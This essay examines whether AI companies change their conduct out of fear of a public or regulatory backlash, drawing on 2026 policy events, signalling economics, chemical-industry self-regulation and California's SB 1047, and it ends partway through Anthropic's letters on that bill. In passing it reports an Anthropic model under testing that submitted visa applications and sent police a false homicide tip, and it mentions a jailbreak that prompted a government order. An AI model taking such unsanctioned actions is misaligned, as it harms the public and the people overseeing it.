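# Do AI Companies Act on Fear of a Backlash, or Only Argue from It?

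## What AI companies mean by a backlash

AI companies often warn that a serious accident or scandal would turn the public and lawmakers against the whole industry and lead to harsh, badly designed rules. Has that expectation changed what the companies do, or has it mainly given them an argument for the rules they already prefer?

The most relevant companies here are frontier developers, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They usually include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In the United States, they are subject to few AI-specific laws. As of September 2026, Congress had done little to rein them in, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Most of the rules that will eventually bind these companies do not exist yet, so predicting how an accident would change the rules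 is politically useful, whether or not the person making the prediction believes it.

In this debate, a backlash is a hostile reaction against AI companies by the public, lawmakers, regulators or courts. It often affects other companies as well as the one at fault.

### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. One company has an accident. Its model helps a stranger carry out a cyberattack, say, or does damage while acting on its own.
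2. People blame AI companies as a group, because few voters or legislators follow the differences between one developer's precautions and another's.
3. Politicians respond quickly and write poor rules, which cost a great deal and prevent little.
4. Every developer pays, the careful ones included.

A developer that believes these warnings has a selfish reason to spend more on safety and to want its rivals to do the same. It also has a reason to ask legislators for moderate rules now, because it would prefer them to the rules a frightened legislature would write later. But a company can ask for moderate rules without spending more on safety, and much of the dispute over these warnings is about whether companies are doing that.

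Anthropic expressed this worry in *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, a month after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The company urged governments to act within eighteen months and warned that delay might lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that holds back progress and still fails to prevent the risks. This warning matches the third step almost exactly. The accident and the spreading anger are only implied, since Anthropic did not describe the event that would provoke such regulation.

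Anthropic instead wanted rules close to what it already did. Since September 2023 it has had a safety framework, a published policy on the dangerous abilities a company tests its models for and the safeguards each one triggers. Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, uses if-then rules. If a model reaches a defined level of ability in an area such as biological weapons, stricter safety and security measures apply. In the 2024 post, Anthropic asked for laws that would make companies publish such policies, along with risk evaluations for each new generation of models, and that would give someone a way to verify the statements. It also wrote that governments should push companies toward stronger policies while keeping the law itself simple. It described its own policy as a prototype for regulation. That is reasonable if the policy works, but it is also convenient for Anthropic.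 Critics of the industry call the convenient case regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they bind.

People outside the industry tell the same story. *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), from the think tank Brookings, predicts that abuses will accumulate, people will demand action, and policymakers will respond, as they did with cars, television and the internet. But Brookings expected policymakers to act on documented evidence and correct real problems, while Anthropic expected them to regulate badly. People who agree that a backlash is coming can therefore disagree about whether to dread it, and those who want more oversight of AI may welcome it as a way to get that oversight.

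Facebook's history partly supports the argument. In 2018 the Cambridge Analytica scandal showed how easily outsiders could misuse Facebook users' data, and three years later Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave lawmakers internal documents about child safety. Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, reported that technology executives then faced repeated hearings before angry members of Congress, federal privacy legislation stalled, and California and 19 other states passed their own data protection laws. Those laws reach well beyond Facebook, so the anger did spread. There is less evidence of haste, since the states took about six years to pass their laws and Congress never finished its own.

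A much faster case began on October 8, 2026, when Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. Police in Philadelphia had also received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model. By the next day, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, had announced that every AI company, not only Anthropic, must disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

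Still, this only partly matches the warning. AI companies had been publishing accounts of their models' misbehavior for weeks, so Anthropic's disclosure probably triggered the mandate without being its only cause. The task force named no penalty for companies that don't report. A duty to report incidents is also fairly mild, and is closer to the transparency Anthropic had asked for in 2024 than to the crushing rules in the warning.

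### Four kinds of reaction

People use "backlash" to mean at least four things: new laws, hostile opinion, sudden executive action, and investigations or lawsuits. A company may fear one of these without much fearing the others. The United States saw examples of each in 2026, although the example of a new law is still a bill.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled that bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 23, when several company leaders were themselves calling for more government oversight. According to its official summary, the bill would outlaw any AI system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Companies that broke the law would face what Sanders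 and Casar call the corporate death penalty, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

The link to accidents is explicit. Sanders and Casar announced their plan earlier that month after a string of AI-powered cyberattacks, according to *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, a Politico report by Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026). Sanders complained that "Big Tech companies" were losing control of their technology and did not single out a developer, which is the blurring we would expect if the backlash argument is right. But the attacks did not create the sponsors' views, since Sanders had already called for a moratorium on data center construction and, in June, had proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Some of the bill's supporters were industry insiders rather than angry outsiders, including a researcher at OpenAI and an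 engineer at Google DeepMind. Fortune reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in Congress, which Republicans then controlled.

Each of the fifty states can also pass its own AI law without waiting for Congress. Where state and federal law conflict, federal law wins, and Congress can go further and bar the states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call both of these preemption. In May 2025, as Brookings noted, Congress was considering a version that would have stopped enforcement of state AI rules for ten years. Anthropic had written in 2024 that it preferred a federal law, which could preempt state rules, with state laws as a backstop in case Congress moved too slowly. Preemption would appeal to a company that expects hasty lawmaking because the company would have to worry about only one legislature instead of fifty-one.

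Hostile opinion is easier to document than hostile law. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted on September 24–28, 2026. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought it too slow, and a quarter thought the pace about right. Among Democrats, 76% thought AI was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, so the overall majority is not in doubt.

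Accidents may not have produced that majority. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but this only returned it to about its 2023 level of 40%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not blame any particular accident either. In August 2026 he called the problem a crisis of trust and said that ordinary people had been suspicious of companies, governments and the technology industry for decades (Ma, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, 2026).

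The November midterm elections gave mixed evidence of how much this mood affects votes. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and that political groups that spent heavily in favor of AI struggled to turn the money into victories. Large majorities of voters opposed data centers in their own communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*. Yet AI came last, at 1%, when Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked people what had driven their vote. Mills (2026), who cited that figure in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, also reported that when respondents were asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

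So the hostility is widespread but, for most people, not urgent. A shocking accident might make it urgent, as the companies' warning assumes, but these polls don't test that. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the same Newsweek event that voters felt the world was slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing AI had done. Even a developer with a spotless safety program might do little to change that feeling.

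The executive branch can act against an AI company without a vote in Congress or majority support in a poll. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a government order under export control law that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, the company shut both models off for every customer. The main account of these events comes from an interested party, in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to the statement, the letter gave no specific reason, and the concern was a "jailbreak," a method of getting around a model's safeguards, that exposed only a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

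The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions about two and a half weeks later, but only a group of government-approved organizations regained access to Mythos 5. According to the Associated Press story *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (ABC News, 2026), Anthropic traced the affair to a report from researchers at Amazon, its main cloud provider. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

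Anthropic had warned of a hasty, burdensome response to an accident. This episode was hasty and burdensome, and it came soon after the eighteen months in Anthropic's 2024 post ran out, but no accident preceded it. Nobody had reported an attack, only a weakness that someone might exploit. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry, and it asked for a process set out in statute that would still let the government block unsafe models. Policy analysts Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer made a related complaint in a post that appears in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, predicting that unexplained orders would lead companies to release new models more slowly. If they are right, a backlash can change how companies behave without making any model safer.

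Investigations and lawsuits rely on existing laws. On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The investigation had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Also on October 14, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

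How a company responds to the threat of a backlash depends on which kind it fears. If it fears a new statute, it will send lobbyists to legislatures. If it fears a sudden government order, it has more reason to keep officials informed and stay on friendly terms with them. If it fears FTC scrutiny of its marketing, it has reason to promise less or to keep its promises. These threats also differ in how many companies they affect. A ban or a sour public mood affects every developer, so a company that fears either has a stake in its rivals' safety as well as its own. A subpoena goes to a named company and asks about that company's records, so fear of the FTC can explain why a developer cleans up its own practices, but not much concern about anyone else's.

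### A backlash against AI or against regulating it

Anthropic's 2024 post also describes a second fear, nearly the opposite of the first. Anthropic wrote that one of the worst things that could happen to the effort to prevent catastrophes would be for the rules it needs to become linked with "burdensome or illogical rules." This backlash would be against safety regulation, and it could happen without an accident. A legislature could pass a clumsy law in the name of safety, companies and their customers would bear the cost without seeing a benefit, and people who remembered that law would resist the next safety bill. This would hurt those who want AI regulated, but companies that would rather have no rules might welcome it.

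The two fears lead to different advice about an imperfect bill. Someone who worries only about a backlash against AI should probably support it, because whatever passes after a disaster will be worse. Someone who worries only about a backlash against regulation should hold out for a better one. Anthropic had both worries, and its answer was to legislate soon but narrowly. Its assessment of SB 1047 reflected the tension between them. The company was positive about the bill overall, but called it imperfect and observed that it had not won over enough of the people it affected. Another developer could have the same two fears, weigh them differently and oppose the same bill.

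This makes an appeal to backlash a poor guide to what a company will ask for. An argument that can support either side of a vote is useful to a lobbyist, but an honest person who saw two real dangers would also make it. David Evan Harris, a former member of Meta's responsible AI team who has helped California legislators draft AI bills, leans toward the cynical reading. Miller reported that Harris, having learned how the industry waters down or kills bills it dislikes, said people should be skeptical when AI chief executives ask for regulation.

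A company that warns about AI's dangers risks adding to the backlash it fears. ABC News reported that officials had grown more worried in the months before the June order, after Anthropic warned that its own Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could use. According to Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor cited in Mills, executives' warnings about job losses and other risks had also reinforced the public's anxieties. A developer could therefore respond to the fear of a backlash by saying less, without changing its models. Ma reported that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both softened their public messages about AI and jobs as their companies prepare to sell shares to the public. But Amodei rejects silence as a strategy, arguing that honesty about the risks damages public trust no more than playing them down does, and may damage it less.

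## How to tell a motive from an argument

To tell whether a company acts on fear of a backlash, we need to know what it would have done without the fear. Counting its warnings or judging how worried its executives look doesn't help much, because a developer might warn about a backlash every week and change nothing. A developer that says less in public because it fears a backlash has changed its conduct, even though this doesn't make its models safer.

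Fear of a backlash is a motive for a company's action if the company would have acted differently without that fear. Suppose a developer holds back a new model for a month to fix a flaw. If its largest customer had already insisted on the fix, the developer would have waited anyway, so fear was not the motive, even if the developer did fear a backlash. The definition applies to each action separately, so fear might explain a delay but not how many safety researchers the company hires. Fear can also explain part of an action, as when it extends a two-week delay to a month.

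Nobody can observe how a company would have acted without fear of a backlash. The best substitute is to compare its actions with what it did when the threat was weaker, or with what similar companies did in places where the threat was weaker.

In this section, a statement counts as lobbying rhetoric if the speaker makes it to influence the people who write the rules, whether or not the speaker believes it. A claim can therefore be rhetoric and still describe a genuine motive.

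Suppose executives from three AI companies warn a Senate committee about a backlash. The first expects one, has doubled the safety budget because of it, and describes the danger to win votes for a moderate bill. This warning is meant to persuade, and it also truthfully explains why the company acts as it does. The second expects a backlash just as firmly, but corporate customers already require every test the company might have added, so this sincere belief doesn't change what the company does. The third doesn't expect a backlash, and promises to test every model before release because the promise sounds responsible. Two years later the third company wants to skip a test, but runs it because employees remember the promise, reporters can quote it, and a consumer protection agency could treat breaking it as deception.

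Most formal theory doesn't account for insincere promises that later become binding. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides earlier work into models in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, and models in which they can lie without penalty. Real companies can usually lie, but face some penalty for it.

Companies can also use the precautions they have taken as an argument against doing more. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a study of voluntary pollution cuts, mention that the chemical company Union Carbide had cited its membership in an industry safety program as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. The program may still have been worth having.

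### Why a frightened company might hire lobbyists

Simple arithmetic shows that a company with a real fear of backlash may spend its money on lobbying instead of safety.

Write p for the chance of a serious accident over some period, q for the chance that harsh rules follow the accident, and L for what those rules would cost the company. The company's expected loss is

p × q × L.

Suppose p = 0.10, q = 0.5 and L = $10 billion, so the expected loss is $500 million. If the company spends $100 million on safety work that cuts p to 0.08, the expected loss falls to $400 million and the company breaks even. If it spends the same amount on lobbying that cuts q to 0.3, the expected loss falls to $300 million and the company comes out $100 million ahead.

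This company would not have spent its $100 million on lobbying without the fear of a backlash, so the fear is a real motive, although it doesn't make anyone safer.

Because the three terms multiply, the same percentage cut in any one of them saves the same amount. In the example, safety work reduced p by 20% and lobbying reduced q by 40%, so lobbying saved more. If $100 million of safety work could halve the chance of an accident instead, it would save $250 million, which is more than the lobbying would. The better choice therefore depends largely on how hard it is to make a model safer compared with how hard it is to sway a legislature, and a company might be badly wrong about both.

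Lobbying also makes safety work less valuable to the company. Once q falls to 0.3, cutting p from 0.10 to 0.08 saves only $60 million, which no longer covers the cost of the work. A developer that felt sure Congress would protect it from harsh rules would have one less selfish reason to be careful.

The formula leaves out two reasons to spend on safety. An accident is expensive even if no rule follows, because of lawsuits and lost customers. If those came to $5 billion, the original safety work would save another $100 million and be worth as much as lobbying. Visible precautions might also reduce q, since legislators may be slower to punish an industry they have seen taking care. Damage to outsiders doesn't count in the formula unless the company cares about it or a court makes the company pay.

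Maxwell and colleagues built a formal model of how companies can prevent regulation by taking precautions. In the model, companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organize and lobby for a stricter law, and the companies lobby against them if they do. Finally, the companies make and sell their goods. Because campaigning takes time and money, companies can cut pollution somewhat less than the law would have required and still keep consumers from campaigning. As campaigning gets easier, companies have to cut more.

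Greater fear of a backlash leads companies to do more to prevent one, but only up to a point. If campaigning becomes very easy, persuading consumers not to campaign may cost too much, and companies stop trying. A developer may also stop trying if it thinks harsh rules are coming whatever it does. So a company that does little may be complacent or may have given up.

So far the harsh rules have fallen on one company, but the backlash argument depends on blame spreading. Suppose any of five identical developers might have an accident, and each would lose $10 billion under the rules that followed. One of them could spend $150 million on safety work that cuts the whole industry's chance of an accident from 0.10 to 0.09. That would save each developer $100 million on average, or $500 million in total, so the work is well worth doing for the industry. But the developer that pays for it would spend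 $150 million to save itself $100 million. Each developer would therefore rather be a free rider, benefiting from precautions that others pay for. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, finds the same difficulty across industries that try to regulate themselves, because the costs of failure often fall on the whole industry.

Lobbying has free riders too, since a lower q helps every rival. But a trade association can probably collect dues and hire a lobbyist more easily than it can check what happens inside its members' laboratories.

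Free riding needn't wipe out all effort. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, companies that can't coordinate still contribute a little when each one's share decides whether regulation comes, though not as much as they could sustain by acting together. Maxwell and colleagues also cite evidence that voluntary pollution cuts were more common in industries that weren't dominated by a few companies. That counts against the expectation that a handful of developers would limit free riding better than an industry with hundreds of firms.

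A developer that fears a backlash has an honest reason to ask for binding rules, because the rules would make its rivals do their share. But a developer that wanted to burden its rivals would ask for much the same rules.

### Four explanations and five tests

Fear of regulation is only one reason companies take precautions. *Master Works in Corporate Sustainability*, a collection of research on why companies adopt environmental programs, lists it alongside activist campaigns, consumer demand and pressure from investors. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon adds that pollution may result from inefficient production, in which case reducing it saves money.

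There are four main possible explanations for an AI company's behavior. The company may fear a backlash. It may want favorable rules, such as ones that cost its rivals more than they cost it. It may be concerned about the harm itself, and want to prevent an accident even if nobody would blame the company. Or it may have ordinary commercial reasons, such as customers who want reliable products, recruits who want to work somewhere responsible, and lawyers who worry about liability. The table shows what we would expect to see under each explanation.

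| Test | Backlash fear | Pursuit of favorable rules | Concern about the harm itself | Ordinary commercial reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Pays for precautions or lobbying, up to the loss it expects to avoid | Pays for lobbying, and for precautions that would cost rivals more | Pays for precautions beyond any loss to itself | Pays where customers, recruits or courts reward it |
| Conduct out of public view | Careful wherever a failure could become public | Laxer than its public statements | Same as in public | Careful where a customer or court could check |
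| Support for a rule it dislikes | Sometimes, to avoid a worse one | No | Yes, if the rule reduces the danger | Rarely |
| Timing | Effort rises with scandals, hearings and bills | Statements cluster around votes on bills | Effort rises as models become more dangerous | Effort follows contracts, hiring and lawsuits |
| Reaction to a rival's failure | Alarm, tighter checks of its own, a push for common standards | Presses for rules it already wanted | Looks for the same fault in its own models and shares what it finds | Advertises its own record to the rival's customers |

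Most companies will have more than one of these motives, and different people inside them will have different ones. A founder may worry about catastrophe while the sales staff worry about a contract. The useful question is which motive a particular decision depended on.

A company's private conduct is the best test of whether it is concerned about the harm itself, but it is also the hardest test to apply. Outsiders learn about that conduct mainly through leaks, court records and subpoenas, which tend to come after something has gone wrong, so the sample they see is biased.

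Timing is easier to observe. Nash surveyed the environmental codes that American trade associations impose on their members and found that the codes emerged in industries that citizens and government considered untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. We would expect this pattern if the threat of regulation prompts action, but also if associations write codes to have something to show Congress, so we can't tell from a code's timing whether it changed anything.

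More capable AI models are more dangerous and also produce more scandals, so a company's concern about harm and its fear of a backlash will usually rise together. The two motives are easier to tell apart when one rises and the other falls. If Congress blocked state AI laws and passed nothing in their place while models kept getting more powerful, a company moved by the danger would have more reason to keep up its precautions, while one moved mainly by fear of legislation would have less.

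A rival's accident is a fairly good test of whether a company is motivated by fear of a backlash or by commercial interest. The accident is good news for the company if only customers matter, but bad news if the public blames the whole industry, even if the company's own record is spotless. It can be both, so a company might reassure its rival's customers and also call for industry standards.

Outsiders who want to check whether a company ever supports a rule it dislikes first have to work out which rules it dislikes. What a rule would cost the company is a better guide than its complaints, because a company may complain loudly about a bill that would cost it little.

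### Cheap talk and costly signals

The cost test deserves more attention than the others because economists have worked out in some detail when words alone are informative.

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff. Such a statement can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a worker, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who doesn't. If Sally would enjoy a demanding job only if she is able, and would prefer an easy job otherwise, she can tell the employer whether she is able, because she gains nothing by lying. But if the demanding job pays more and she wants it either way, she will claim to be able whatever the truth, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

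A developer that warns of a backlash in order to get mild rules may be in Sally's second situation. If it wants mild rules whether or not a backlash is likely, it will give the warning either way.

Between these extremes, talk can carry some information if it stays vague. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that a speaker whose interests partly conflict with the listener's will report only a broad range in which the truth lies. In an invented example, a developer knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while the legislature knows only that every value is equally likely. The legislature wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, and the developer wants them 0.1 less strict.

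If the legislature took exact numbers at face value, the developer would understate the danger every time, so two vague messages work better. The developer says "serious" if the danger is above 0.7 and "mild" otherwise, and the legislature sets strictness at the middle of the matching range, which is 0.85 for "serious" and 0.35 for "mild." At a danger of exactly 0.7, the developer would like strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both. It prefers the result of saying "serious" above that point and "mild" below it, so it has no reason to lie. But if the gap between what the two sides want grows to 0.25, the cutoff moves to the top of the scale and the legislature learns nothing from the messages.

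When the two sides want directly opposite things, talk doesn't help either of them. *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, notes that both sides do exactly as well as they would if the speaker's messages carried no information.

Developers and legislators share an interest in avoiding a disaster, so a developer's broad statement that its models are dangerous may well be informative. It is less clear why anyone should trust the developer on exactly how strict the law should be.

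Actions can reveal more, but only under a condition people often forget. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who can't tell apart two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker half that. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else.

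A less productive worker will skip education if 2 − y is less than 1, that is, if y is more than 1. A more productive worker will get it if 2 − y/2 is more than 1, that is, if y is less than 2. So any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the two groups perfectly. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

An expensive act is therefore a costly signal only if a company that has the motive loses less by it, on balance, than a company that doesn't. A $100 million gift to a university for safety research costs a sincere company as much as an insincere one and brings both the same good publicity. A three-month delay before releasing a model loses both companies the same sales, but the sincere company values the reduced chance of an accident. It loses less on balance, so a delay is better evidence of the motive than a gift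 that costs the same amount.

A reliable signal may have no other benefit. In Spence's example, education makes nobody more productive, and if the two groups are the same size, everyone would be better off if no one signaled. A company could likewise prove its sincerity with an expensive precaution that prevents no harm.

Support for a law is a particularly poor sign of motive. Bruce Yandle, an economist who went to work reviewing federal regulations in 1976, was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them. His 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists* compared the politics of regulation to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists and bootleggers can both support such laws without ever meeting. The Baptists do so for moral reasons, and the bootleggers do so because, as the Cato Institute's *Does Freedom Need Bootleggers*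 explains, the laws reduce competition from legal sellers.

Knowing that someone supports Sunday closing doesn't tell us whether they are a bootlegger or a Baptist. A company can be both at once, since a rule may prevent a disaster and also hurt a rival. Changes in a company's arguments offer another clue. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) found that the moral arguments that succeed vary a great deal from one administration to another. If a company keeps asking for the same rule but changes its reasons with the party in power, those reasons probably aren't why it wants the rule.

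### How much should one act change our minds?

Suppose we think a company is equally likely to act on fear of a backlash or only to argue from it. The company then endorses a bill that requires little more than the company already does. Suppose also that 80% of companies that act on the fear would endorse such a bill, and so would 70% of companies that only argue from it. These percentages are invented, as are the others in this part. We multiply our even starting odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.8 to 0.7, and get odds of 8 to 7. The probability that the company acts on the fear is now 53%, barely above the 50% we started with.

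Now suppose the company delays a profitable model instead. If 30% of companies with the motive would do that, and only 10% of those without it, then even odds that the company has the motive become 3 to 1, or 75%. The delay is evidence of the motive even though most companies with it wouldn't delay, because companies without it would delay much less often.

We would need nine easy endorsements to shift our view as much as that one delay, assuming each endorsement is independent evidence. Nine statements from the same policy department are closer to one statement repeated, so they would shift it less.

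Not taking a costly action is weaker evidence than taking one. If the company doesn't delay, the ratio is 0.7 to 0.9, which lowers the probability only from 50% to 44%. So critics shouldn't conclude too much from one release that went ahead on schedule, though a long run of them would be stronger evidence.

A costly act is also weaker evidence of backlash fear once we allow for the other explanations. Suppose each of the four possible motives has a 25% chance of being the main one, and a delay has a 30% chance of happening under backlash fear, 40% under concern about the harm itself, and 10% under each of the cynical and commercial motives. After a delay, the chance that backlash fear is the main motive rises only to 33%, while concern about the harm rises to 44% and the other two fall to 11% each. To distinguish backlash fear from concern about the harm, we would need one of the other tests,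 such as what the company does when the political threat recedes.

### Evidence from the chemical industry

Economists have measured how the threat of regulation affects polluters. Maxwell and colleagues looked at 17 toxic chemicals that American factories released between 1987 and 1992. The chemicals were unregulated at the time, yet total releases fell by 40%. Did companies cut more where they had more reason to expect regulation?

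Nobody can measure the threat directly, so the study used membership of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a stand-in. The rationale was that a state with many members already has people who care about pollution and an organization through which they can press for a law. The study then compared membership with the amount of chemicals released per dollar of goods shipped, for each state and year. Because pollution might itself affect how many people join a conservation group or where they choose to live, the study used a statistical method meant to remove that influence.

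States with more members had lower releases. The average state had 2.2 members per thousand residents, and one more member per thousand was associated with releases about 5% below the average rate. The result was statistically significant at the 5% level, but only narrowly. A separate analysis found that states with higher membership also made larger reductions over the whole period. The version that Maxwell and colleagues published in 2000 also concluded that a greater threat of regulation leads companies to cut their releases.

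The effect is modest compared with the general trend. Releases fell every year by about 9% of the average rate, after allowing for membership and the other factors in the analysis. Maxwell and colleagues suspect that the threat also explains part of this decline, because a 1986 law had forced companies to disclose their releases, which made it easier for citizens to campaign. They couldn't test this because nobody had collected the figures before the law.

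The larger problem is that membership reflects more than the threat of regulation. A state with many conservationists has more people who might push for a law, but also more customers who dislike polluters, more activists to embarrass them and more employees who would rather not work for them. Investors cared too. Maxwell and colleagues cite research which found that the companies whose share prices fell most when the figures first came out later made larger cuts than their industry peers. So the study is decent evidence that outside pressure changed conduct, but weaker evidence that fear of regulation did so by itself.

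A second study concerns the chemical industry's joint response to its worsening reputation. In December 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with a program called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. AI developers say they fear a very similar situation.

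King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program made its members cleaner. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. About 130 of the companies belonged to the program in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

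Members started out dirtier than their competitors. They were also larger and better known, so they had more to lose from a bad reputation. After the program began, they improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler analyses they improved more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that membership made things worse, but more confident that it had not helped.

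The industry as a whole did get cleaner, with emissions weighted by toxicity falling by nearly half over the period. From 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among companies outside the program, but by only about 2 points among its members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned public attention toward companies that had not joined, or that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start than they were. The Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed the overall improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

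So public pressure may well have affected chemical companies even though their joint program in response to it did not work. The program's design helps explain why. It recommended over 100 practices but set no pollution levels, and King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress. One board member described the association's approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

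King and Lenox also contrast the chemical companies with a fishing community. A community that overfishes loses its fish, whatever people think of it. The chemical companies were protecting their reputation, which an association can sometimes protect by changing what people believe instead of what its members do. This is a real example of the choice between safety work and lobbying.

In 2002 a defender of Responsible Care told The Chronicle that a modernized management system had replaced the program's old codes, and that a new security program included third-party checks. Those changes came after the period King and Lenox studied, so their results can't show whether checking helped.

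Nuclear power offers some reason to think it might. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged that the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had greatly reduced the risk of accidents after Three Mile Island. His research was a case study and lacked the comparison group the chemical study had. Nuclear companies also faced less competition, but their institute had the backing of a government regulator. Twice, the institute gave the regulator its private assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

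## What developers asked for on California's SB 1047 and its successor

In 2024 California nearly enacted a law that would have let the state enforce AI companies' safety promises. The nuclear industry's safety body had a government ready to back it with enforcement, which the chemical industry's program lacked. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February. The legislature passed it in August after months of amendments, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53.

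AI companies wrote to state officials about both bills. We can check their letters to see whether they cited fear of a backlash as a reason for their requests, and whether any company accepted a rule that would have burdened it.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The final version of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that 10²⁶ operations was roughly ten times the computation used to train any existing model, so at first the bill would have covered only models not yet built. It would also have applied to a company that spent more than $10 million on further training of someone else's covered model.

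SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harms." These included the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon to cause mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Crimes on the same scale by a model acting with little human supervision also counted.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety and security protocol, which is much the same as a safety framework. It would have had to publish the protocol with sensitive details redacted and show the full version to the state attorney general on request. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable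 risk of one. From 2026 it would also have needed a yearly outside audit. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model, to the attorney general.

The attorney general could have sued a developer for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. The fines would have applied only if the violation had hurt someone, involved damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. But the attorney general could also have asked a court to make a company comply before any of that had happened. Seeking penalties or court orders before any damage has occurred is called pre-harm enforcement.

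The attorney general could also have sought damages, which might have cost a careless developer more than the fines. A court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its protocol and how it compared with rivals' protocols.

Other provisions would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill would also have protected workers who told the state about a dangerous model, even if their employer had broken no law.

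### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on July 23 about an earlier, harsher version of the bill. That version would have created a regulator called the Frontier Model Division and let the state seek large penalties for an inadequate protocol even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic refused to support it. The company promised its support if legislators made every change it proposed, but left open whether it would support a bill with only some of them.

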